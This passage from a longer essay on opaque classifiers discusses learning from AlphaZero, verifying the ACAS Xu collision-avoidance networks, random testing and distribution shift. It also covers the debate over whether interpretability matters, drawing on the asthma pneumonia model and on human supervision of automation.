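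The novelty score measures what is distinctive about AlphaZero's games, but a grandmaster may already understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. The grandmasters' comments are more direct evidence of what people don't know. They described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

In one example, AlphaZero, playing White, could develop a bishop directly to e3. It instead moves the bishop to g5, lets a black pawn attack it from h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up where it could have gone directly, but the pawn's move has weakened the black king's position. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

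Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues thought the combination was new, but they found it hard to say what this position had in common with others that shared the concept. They therefore taught the concepts through examples, without naming them.

### The grandmasters' scores

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried four puzzles for each concept. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without naming or describing the concepts. Finally, the players tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had split the puzzles randomly between the first and last stages, so neither set was deliberately easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

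| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score nearly doubled. But the gains of 42 points for the first player and 9 for the fourth are very rough estimates, because one puzzle is worth about 8 points for the first player and 7 for the fourth. The first player also started at zero, so that score could not have fallen.

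Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total, and however those 11 are divided among the concepts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. At best, the improvement would still be statistically significant, with p around 0.02. A simpler test that counts only the rises and falls gives p = 0.11. Both calculations treat the concepts as independent, although each player contributed scores for several.

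A larger problem is that no group of players took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines on the chosen concepts. The first test may have served as practice. Seeing the solutions may also have taught the players to expect strange moves without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas.

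The control used in the experiment with machine students would also work for people. Each grandmaster could study AlphaZero's lines for half of the concepts and spend the same amount of time on its lines in random positions. The researchers would then test the player on all the concepts. Better scores on the studied concepts would show that the chosen examples taught something specific. To meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, the researchers would also have to show that an explanation helped more than the examples alone.

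There is also no database to confirm that AlphaZero's moves were right, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Its preferences can vary from one training run to another. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at Black's reply in a well-known opening. Two runs gave one move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different move 86% and 89%. Many strong players consider the two moves equally good. A student who learned from one version would be scored as wrong against another. This is less of a problem for the grandmasters' puzzles, because the researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated as nearly equal.

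The study is best read as a promising pilot. It shows that some of the world's strongest players can come closer to AlphaZero's choices after studying briefly. It would take a larger trial with a control group to show that the players had learned the concepts the researchers extracted.

### Whether people play better

Studies of professional games include far more players and decisions than a laboratory test. Go offers an unusually clear comparison because the change came suddenly. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years, and that Go players were taking inspiration from AlphaGo's games.

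In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after programs surpassed people. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves tended to be better than before.

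This is much stronger evidence of improvement than four grandmasters can provide, but weaker evidence about its cause, because nobody assigned some professionals to study with programs and others to work without them. Players who copy a program's style will also score well when a similar program rates their moves. But such programs beat every human player, so their ratings are probably a good guide to the quality of most moves.

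The improvement may also come more from memory than from understanding. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (2025) that professionals' moves improved most early in the game. Games often begin in similar ways, so players can memorise a program's recommended opening moves without knowing the reasons for them.

The effect is harder to isolate in chess, where programs overtook people earlier and then kept improving for decades. World champion Magnus Carlsen's team was quick to study AlphaZero's games, and Carlsen did not lose a game of classical chess in 2019. He was already the world's best player, so his record is little evidence of what AlphaZero contributed. Sadler told The Gradient about one idea that AlphaZero had inspired but the team had invented. They reasoned that since AlphaZero favored one plan, it might also favor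 another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play anything of the kind.

Researchers could separate memory from understanding by looking at moves played after a game departs from all earlier recorded games. If players who study with programs also improve at these moves, and improve more than similar players who don't, they have probably learned something they can apply themselves.

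## Checking a classifier without understanding it

People can learn from a strong chess program and still be unable to predict where it will go wrong. Anyone who relies on such a program needs a way to check its answers without following its reasoning. The best evidence comes from comparing its answers with the right ones in every possible case. The next best is a proof that the classifier meets a stated requirement across a range of cases, followed by a random sample with no errors. Precautions during use, such as monitoring, are weaker because they often reveal an error only after it has done harm.

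### Comparing every answer

A classifier for chess endgames can be checked against a database on every position. The same complete check works in other fields if the cases are few enough and someone has a table of right answers.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in tables. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a grid of encounters that differ in distance, angle, speed and a few other attributes. The five tables have nearly 90 million entries each and need over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks that imitate the tables and take up under 3 megabytes.

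*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these networks with the tables, entry by entry.

| Network | Agreement where no turn is necessary | Agreement where a turn is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference. If 95% of encounters needed no turn, the first network would agree with the table in 0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44 = 95.7% of cases, even though it disagrees in over 40% of the encounters that call for a turn. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, but the comparison does not separate them from dangerous ones.

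A complete list of errors also lets developers correct them without understanding the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran networks on every grid point for two simplified versions of the system. They stored the points that a network got wrong in a small table, which the program checks first. The best-balanced networks were right for at least 97% of the data, and adding the error table removed all errors on the grid. The network and error table together were nearly a thousand times smaller than the full table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

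This guarantee covers only the grid points, and real encounters usually fall between them. A developer can round each encounter to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so that the network receives only checked inputs.

### Checking the oracle

An exhaustive comparison is only as reliable as the database used as its oracle. Shapiro suggested having someone else build a second database independently and comparing the two byte for byte, but this takes a lot of resources and both builders may make the same mistake. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of no other way to validate a database, and set out to build their own for queen against two bishops. When they moved their programs to a different computer, they found discrepancies between the two systems that took five months to debug.

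Checking results against known facts takes less work. Shapiro combined two of Ken Thompson's databases to find out when White should promote a pawn to a rook instead of a queen. He found exactly one position in which the rook wins and the queen does not, and it comes from a famous chess study of 1895. The match made him more confident in the data, but he did not regard it as proof.

Comparing Shapiro's database with induced rules was a more thorough check, and it exposed the stalemate mistake. He warned against correcting an error found this way as an isolated exception, because its cause may affect a whole class of positions.

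The ACAS Xu tables also need checking, because their designers calculated them from a simplified model of how aircraft move. A network that matches the tables perfectly will reproduce any mistakes in that model.

### Proving a stated property

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a classifier meets a precise requirement for every input in a region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. The method is easiest to follow for a decision tree. Suppose a tree gives advice based on the distance to another aircraft and the speed at which the two are approaching each other:

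```
if the distance is under 2,000 feet then
    turn
else if the closing speed is over 300 feet per second then
    turn
else
    clear of conflict
```

The tree must advise a turn whenever the distance is under 4,000 feet and the closing speed is over 200 feet per second. Only one path ends in "clear of conflict", and it applies when the distance is at least 2,000 feet and the closing speed is at most 300 feet per second. An encounter at 3,000 feet and 250 feet per second satisfies both sets of conditions, so it is a counterexample to the requirement. If the requirement covered only closing speeds over 300 feet per second, no encounter could satisfy both sets, and the checker would have proved that the requirement holds for the whole region.

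The work of checking a tree grows with its number of leaves, so Quinlan's 177-node tree would be easy to check. A group of trees that vote is harder, because the checker may have to consider combinations of paths, one from each tree. Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion such combinations. Related attributes can also lead to false alarms. Most combinations of values for Quinlan's 49 attributes cannot occur on the board, so unless the checker is limited to the possible ones, it may find a violation that no chess position can produce.

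For a neural network, the checker works out the range of possible outputs at each layer. The ACAS Xu networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. For example, one unit might compute *x* − *y* and another *y* − *x*, where *x* and *y* are inputs between 0 and 1. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. If the network adds the two outputs, these ranges allow a total of up to 2, so they can't prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

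The checker can then split the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least *y*, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If *x* is less than *y*, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1. The requirement holds in both cases, so the checker has proved it.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so checking one could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases. But the ranges often show that a unit's result is always positive or never positive, so that unit doesn't need to be split into two cases.

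### From days to seconds

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a verification program of the same name and used it to test ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The program proved that none of the 42 networks tested for one property ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checking a second property took more than four days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. It found a counterexample to a third property, an encounter in which a network's advice was inconsistent with the table.

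A fourth property was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample proves only that a classifier and a requirement conflict, and someone still has to decide which to change.

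These problems have since become routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of a yearly contest between verification programs. Each program had 116 seconds to answer each of 186 questions about the ten ACAS Xu properties. Three of the 13 programs answered every question, finding that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

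Image classifiers remain harder to check. The best program settled 63% of a set of 60 questions about whether tiny changes to a picture could alter its class. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and the same program had already failed to settle 18 of them in runs of 1,000 seconds. It had left only 5% unanswered in the full collection of 60,000 questions from which the set came. But these proofs cover only small changes to particular pictures. Nobody can prove that a network recognises every cat, because nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels.

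Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. There were 1,135 such answers in total. An unfinished program gave 955 of them, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one.

A supposed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, which can be tested by running the network on it. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about one type of image network, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No other program produced a counterexample, but the designers of the test had removed most questions that had one. ACT also made ten errors elsewhere, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. The organisers eventually want to require every program to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

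### What the proofs leave out

A verifier proves only the properties that people state. The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of pieces of advice and on how the aircraft respond.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore modelled the flight as well. They made favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flies straight. Their program usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the networks let the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the slower aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back.

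Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system with rounded inputs avoids such near collisions when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and depends on the same favourable assumptions. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision even without rounding.

A developer can also force a network to satisfy stated properties. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes an added layer that corrects any output that violates a property. Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 violated their properties without the layer, and none did with it. But the layer enforces only those properties, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will never advise a turn into the path of a faster aircraft.

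### Testing a random sample

When there are too many cases to check and no useful property to prove, a developer can test the classifier on a random sample. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

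Passing 1,000 random tests without an error rules out only error rates above about 0.3%. In Shapiro's ending with the pawn on a7, a 0.3% error rate would mean errors in about 630 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro's team had no database while they were building their rules, so random tests judged by an expert would have been one way to measure progress. The table shows how likely each version of the rules was to pass 1,000 such tests.

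| Positions misclassified | Chance of no errors in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1,918 | 0.01% |
| 227 | 34% |
| 69 | 72% |
| 15 | 93% |

The random tests would almost certainly have found errors in the first version of the classifier, but they would usually have found none in the last, which misclassified 15 of the 209,718 positions. A 95% chance of finding at least one of those errors would require about 42,000 random tests. With a database, checking every position is only five times as much work.

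If the sample contains one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. A developer who corrects the error needs a fresh sample to claim the bound of 3/*n*, because the new version was made to pass the original tests.

Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Developers tested an early version of the ACAS Xu networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran later ran a hundred batches of that size, using encounters in which the aircraft's relative altitude changes, and found an average of 0.07 near collisions per batch. At that rate, about 93% of batches would contain none. A batch with no near collisions rules out only rates above two in a million, but the rate they measured was about one in 21 million.

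A deliberate search for failures is often more productive than random testing. Danny Kopec found bugs in Shapiro's rules this way, and Bak and Tran found near collisions at speeds that did not come up in any of their random batches. But a deliberate search does not measure how common the failures are, so a developer who also needs to know that has to run random tests as well.

### When use differs from the test

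The bound of 3/*n* applies only if the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in actual use. A change in that mix is called distribution shift. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that learned to recognise German traffic signs and classified 96.5% of German test images correctly. On types of sign that the countries share, it classified 88.2% of Belgian images and 81.5% of Chinese ones correctly. Its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese images as on German ones, which more tests on German signs would not have revealed.

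A shift in how often cases occur can matter even when every case is familiar. The 15 positions that Shapiro's rules got wrong are 0.007% of legal positions. If they made up 1% of the positions that players reached, the error rate would be about 140 times as high.

Sometimes the test cases share a flaw with the training data. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because such patients had received intensive treatment. Testing it on similar records would have made this mistake look correct.

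Monitoring after release can detect some of these problems, but it needs enough cases with known outcomes. Suppose a classifier normally misclassifies 1% of cases, and staff raise an alarm when a month's random sample contains unusually many errors.

| Cases checked per month | Errors needed for an alarm | False alarms | Chance of an alarm in the first month if the error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
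| 100 | 4 | 2% of months | 14% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 3% of months | 78% |

With 100 cases a month, a doubled error rate would probably go unnoticed for several months. If outcomes take years to emerge, staff can at least watch the attributes. A sudden jump in the share of soybean plants with fallen stems, for instance, would have suggested that someone had swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". But this method misses cases where the attributes look the same and the right answer has changed, as when a new disease has the same symptoms as an old one.

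### Abstaining and second opinions

A classifier can also pass difficult or unfamiliar cases to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever a case has a combination of attribute values that did not occur in training. Under this rule, the trees that Quinlan trained on a fifth of the 3-ply descriptions would have made no errors on the rest only because they would have answered none of them, so they would have been no more useful than a look-up table. A practical rule has to let the classifier answer some unfamiliar cases and accept some errors.

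How often a program should abstain depends on how harmful its errors are. The verification contest gives 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one and gives 0 for no answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 150/160, or 93.75%. On 1,080 questions about text classifiers, a program called NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that counted as wrong, for a total of −3,270 points. SobolBox answered only 203 questions, all correctly, and scored 2,030. A hospital could set a threshold in the same way by estimating the harm from a wrong diagnosis and the cost of a doctor's time.

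The system's behavior when the classifier gives no answer must also be safe. ACAS Xu reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is more than 60,760 feet away, which is outside the range the networks were designed for. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the networks advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but the aircraft they were guiding was flying too slowly to avoid it.

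Another precaution is to run a simple rule alongside the classifier and have a person look at every case on which they disagree. Suppose there are two classes, the classifier is wrong in 1% of cases and the rule in 10%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8% of cases. Reviewing these cases will catch 90% of the classifier's errors, but the classifier will be wrong in only one disagreement in twelve. Staff who find that the rule was wrong in the other eleven may stop taking the disagreements seriously.

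The calculation also depends on the errors being independent. A rule that experts write from their own knowledge is more likely to meet this condition than one induced from the same records as the classifier. A surrogate is a particularly poor choice because it is trained to reproduce the classifier's answers, including the wrong ones.

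## Deciding whether opacity is acceptable

Even a well-tested classifier can fail in ways that nobody thought to test for. Defenders of opaque classifiers argue that good tests are still better evidence than a good explanation. Critics reply that some faults can be found only by reading the model, and that people who supervise a machine or live with its decisions need more than a record of accuracy.

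### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London defends opaque classifiers in medicine by pointing out that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors' own judgements can be just as opaque. When they estimate how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, it may be unclear what they are basing the estimate on, or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.

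London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful trial is better evidence than an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. Researchers stopped another trial early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and retinol got cancer and died more often than those who did not. London also argues that a less accurate classifier harms patients by missing diseases or leading to needless tests. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, doctors should not give up accuracy for a model they can explain.

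The comparison with drugs sets a high standard. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there. London wants classifiers to be tested similarly, in trials that compare them with current practice and measure patients' health. London also wants them to be used only for the tasks they were tested for and checked again as practice changes. A classifier tested only on old records has not met this standard, so London's argument gives little support for using it.

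London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this gives designers a reason to build readable systems. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own, an opaque classifier in 92% and a readable one in 90%. If doctors follow the opaque classifier in only half of their cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, they will be right in 86% of cases. If they always follow the readable one, they will be right in 90%. The reply therefore depends on whether doctors make better use of readable systems.

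### Trusting a reliable process

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave a more general defence in 2021. They assume that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can find out whether a classifier is such a process without following its steps, by validating it, testing how it responds to small changes, checking its record in use and drawing on expert knowledge. A doctor can therefore be justified in believing an opaque classifier's answer. Durán and Jongsma do not think this is enough to decide on treatment, which also depends on the patient's values.

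They also doubt that transparency removes the need for trust. Someone who uses one program to explain another has to ask whether the explaining program is reliable, as the researchers who misread LIME's results discovered.

This view faces what philosophers call the generality problem. A process is reliable only for some range of cases, and every patient belongs to many ranges. A classifier might be right for 95% of all patients, 99% of those under fifty and 70% of those under fifty who have asthma. For a forty-year-old with asthma, the last figure is the most relevant, but the test may have included too few such patients to measure it. A readable model shows whether asthma affects the answer and in which direction, though it does not supply the missing figure.

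### The rule that asthma lowers risk

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program had learned readable rules from the same records, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

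Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment brought their death rate below average. The networks had probably learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they did not know what similar patterns the networks might contain, so they recommended using logistic regression with patients instead.

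Testing the networks on withheld records would not have revealed the fault, because those records came from the same hospitals and reflected the same treatment. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they receive intensive care. A model that predicts 5% for patients with asthma will look accurate on the test records, where about 5% of them also died. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can stay at home, these patients lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low, and perhaps 20% of them die. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because hardly any of the records describe a patient with asthma who was treated at home.

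London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could answer. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. In London's view, the mistake was using it to decide whom to treat at home, and a classifier should be tested on the decision it will inform. That is correct, but somebody first has to notice that the two questions differ. A trial of home treatment might have revealed the difference only after patients died, whereas the readable rule showed it before any patient was at risk.

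Reading a model helps only if the reader recognises a suspicious rule. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 14,199 pneumonia patients and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Doctors could explain this because such patients tend to get care sooner, but they might have accepted an equally misleading pattern in an unfamiliar blood test.

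The additive model also weakens the case for the opaque alternatives. Its AUC was about 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, and an expert could correct the score for asthma directly.

### Other ways to get what interpretability is for

Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want to understand a classifier for some further purpose, such as to justify relying on it, to prevent discrimination, or to decide what to do when it disagrees with a person. Each of these aims can often be met in other ways, such as measuring accuracy, comparing error rates between groups, examining the training data or collecting further evidence about a disputed case. Krishnan adds that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and concludes that interpretability is one means among several and deserves no general priority.

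These alternatives can miss faults like the one in the pneumonia model, which treated asthma as protective. An audit for discrimination would compare error rates by race or sex, but nobody would have thought to check asthma. Formal verification likewise tests only the properties someone has specified. Someone who reads a model can find a fault without having listed it in advance, so Krishnan's argument works best where people already know which faults to look for.

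*In defense of the black box* (2019), by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, argues that an answer can be useful even if nobody knows why it is right, and that people too make good decisions they cannot fully explain. Holm concludes that opaque methods are justified when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when the methods give the best results, or when they suggest ideas that people can investigate. Targeted advertising is an example of the first condition. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves illustrate the third, since a player can analyse a strange move before trying it in a game.

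The first condition depends on whom a mistake harms. An advertiser loses almost nothing by showing an advertisement to the wrong person, but someone who never sees a job advertisement may lose a great deal. The second depends on how people measure results. The pneumonia networks had the best results by the usual measure, but that measure could not show the harm they might have done.

### Machines that people have to supervise

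Michie accepted opaque programs for some purposes but objected to them in critical roles. According to Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, he even thought opaque programs might benefit science, because unexpected predictions would force scientists to look for new explanations.

Michie imagined two supervisors who have to step in if an automatic system in a factory, a transport network or national defence malfunctions. The system does something as odd as Thompson's table did when it separated the rook from its king. The supervisors cannot tell whether this is a fault or a clever decision, and the system cannot explain it. In chess the odd moves were correct, so a supervisor who overrode them would have made things worse. In air traffic control or a nuclear power station, overriding a correct decision or allowing a faulty one could be disastrous.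 Michie concluded that such a system's decisions must be "not only scrutable but refutable", so that a person can examine the reasons and show that they are wrong. Michie and Hayes-Michie later wanted useful knowledge to take the form of rules that both computers and people can interpret, which they called the "principle of symmetry". Without it, they wrote, people see the automation of critical functions as dangerous.

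In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge agreed that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace the person can follow, even if those methods are not the most efficient. But she saw reasons why readable methods might not be enough. A company installs an automatic system because it decides better than its operators, and then asks those operators to judge its decisions. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Manual skills also decline without practice, and operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

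This is a serious problem for Michie's proposal, because when a failure develops within seconds, no operator has time to read a reason, however clear it is. For such cases Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, and held that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Michie's proposal makes most sense where people have minutes or hours to decide.

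Operators at the Hoogovens steel mill had time to intervene, but they did not understand the control programs and intervened too late, so output fell. Shapiro quotes the enquiry's recommendation that displays should help operators predict performance and understand the automatic decisions, instead of only showing the state of the process. The enquiry did not ask for simpler programs, so an opaque program with a better display might have been enough.

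The case is weaker evidence than its frequent use suggests. Shapiro took the story from Danny Kopec, who relied on a 1977 report by H. Voysey. Shapiro gives no figure for the loss of output. The control system was also new, and any new system takes time to learn.

Operators can also be responsible for the outcome without having real authority over it, a problem for which Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), cites a 1976 report on Hoogovens. If the consequences for them of wrongly overriding the machine would be too severe, they may stop overriding it. Others protect themselves by rejecting whatever it recommends. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. Explanations alone cannot correct either habit if the organisation punishes one kind of mistake much more than the other.

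### Rudin's objection for high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues against opacity on grounds that do not depend on supervisors. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot match it everywhere, since a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. Some people will therefore get a wrong explanation of their own case, which can hide a wrong decision about bail or medical treatment. The Rashomon argument is also a reason to think a readable model may be just as accurate. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem.

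The first proposal doesn't cover cases where no readable model performs as well, as with many medical images. London opposes giving up accuracy for readability, and Rudin denies that people usually have to, so they disagree much less than their language suggests. They would have to disagree about a case only if a careful search had failed to find a readable model that was as accurate.

Suppose that among 1,000 sick patients an opaque model misses 40 and a readable one misses 50. Each model also has a 5% chance of having learned a harmful pattern that tests cannot detect, which would cause 300 more misses. The opaque model's expected total is 40 + 0.05 × 300 = 55. If readers always find and correct such a pattern, the readable model's expected total stays at 50, and it is the better choice. If they find it only half the time, its expected total is 50 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 300 = 57.5, and the opaque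 model is better. So anyone who argues for readability needs evidence that people find faults in the models they read.

### Whether people catch the errors

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some had a model that used two attributes, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group saw how the model calculated the price, and the other half saw only the result. The researchers designed the models to make nearly identical predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

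People who could see how the two-attribute model worked were best at predicting its prices, but they did not follow its advice more closely. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see its workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment in the series, pointing out the unusual attributes helped remove this disadvantage.

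These participants were not property experts, saw each apartment only briefly, and judged one prediction at a time. The researchers who found the asthma rule had medical knowledge and plenty of time, and they were reviewing a whole model before anybody used it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on users to catch errors case by case, but it provides little evidence about expert review before release.

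Clinicians seem to be affected too. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. They deliberately biased some of the models. For example, one diagnosed pneumonia too readily in patients aged eighty or over. The explanations were coloured areas on the X-ray that showed what had influenced the model.

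| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the explanations recovered only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports Rudin's distrust of explanations added to opaque models. The study did not test readable models, which would have listed the patient's age among the reasons.

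Explanations in words gave one radiologist more useful information. Srinvasan and colleagues describe a system that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Neural networks scored named signs, such as cloudy areas in the lungs, and a decision tree combined the scores. The radiologist reviewed 30 of the system's explanations.

| Radiologist's view of the diagnosis | Explanation sufficient | Explanation incomplete or incorrect |
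|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 4 |
| Wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Unsure | 0 | 4 |

The radiologist rejected 13 explanations, including all five for diagnoses that seemed wrong. One objection was that the system had not mentioned a cloudy area in the upper right lung. This is the kind of refutation Michie wanted, because it identifies what the system overlooked. But the radiologist might have rejected the same diagnoses without an explanation, and a second radiologist rejected different explanations. To measure the benefit of the explanations, researchers would need a comparison group that saw only the diagnoses.

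Objections are most useful when someone can act on them. PEIRS, an early-1990s program that interpreted laboratory results, let a pathologist read the reason for each conclusion and add a rule whenever the conclusion was wrong. The program stayed in routine use for about four years and grew to some 2,000 rules.

A randomised trial from 2025 suggests that training in AI does not prevent overreliance on it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors received diagnostic advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

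In another 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge and Woods. They studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced a program for spotting growths, counting only procedures done without the program. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors whom a hospital relies on to catch a program's errors may become less able to do so each year. A readable program could have the same effect, because doctors lose practice whether or not they understand the program.

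### Who is owed reasons

Someone who has just been refused a loan has limited interest in the classifier's accuracy. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, compare the answer "the algorithm said no" to telling a child "because I said so". Both are reasons of a kind, but neither helps the person understand. They count a reason as an explanation when it is relevant to the question, enables the person to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. A full printout of a decision tree could fail the second condition, while "your application would have succeeded with one fewer missed payment" could meet all three.

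A lender can explain a refusal even if its model is opaque, by running the model repeatedly to find the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision. The applicant still has to trust that the lender ran the model correctly. Even if it is true that missed payments led to the refusal, that does not show that the rule behind it is fair.

Some classifiers are opaque only because their owners want them to be. Woods met developers of commercial systems who worried that competitors might learn enough to copy the product if users could see the rules behind a diagnosis. Such secrecy does not make a classifier more accurate, so London's argument does not justify it.

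### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems but does not ban opaque classifiers. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, and many in medical devices.

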